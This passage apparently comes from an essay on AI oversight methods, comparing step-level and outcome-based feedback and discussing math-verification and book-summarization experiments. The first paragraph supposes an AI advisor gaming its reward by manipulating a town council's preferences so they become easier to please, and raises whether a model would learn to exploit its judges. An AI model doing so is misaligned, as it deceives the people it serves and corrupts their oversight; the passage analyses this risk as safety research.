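Training on steps might also be safer in a way that these experiments did not measure. Suppose an AI advises a town council and is rewarded for how satisfied the councillors are after a year. It could earn more reward by making them easier to please. If they instead rate each piece of advice when they receive it, and later events can't change the rating, the AI gains nothing from altering their future preferences. Uesato and colleagues make this argument for step-level feedback, but their experiments on school mathematics had no users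 to manipulate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* only chose among solutions and never trained the model that wrote them, so it could not show whether that model would learn to exploit the judges.

The book experiment comes closest to providing the evidence needed to support the reply. Most of the labelers' judgments in the tree were about text they could read in minutes, training used no correct summary of the whole book, and people who had read the book judged the summaries only after training. Most of the summaries were much worse than what a person would have written. A current model would surely do better than GPT-3, but a labeler who saw only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* still could not know that the question was about a dance.
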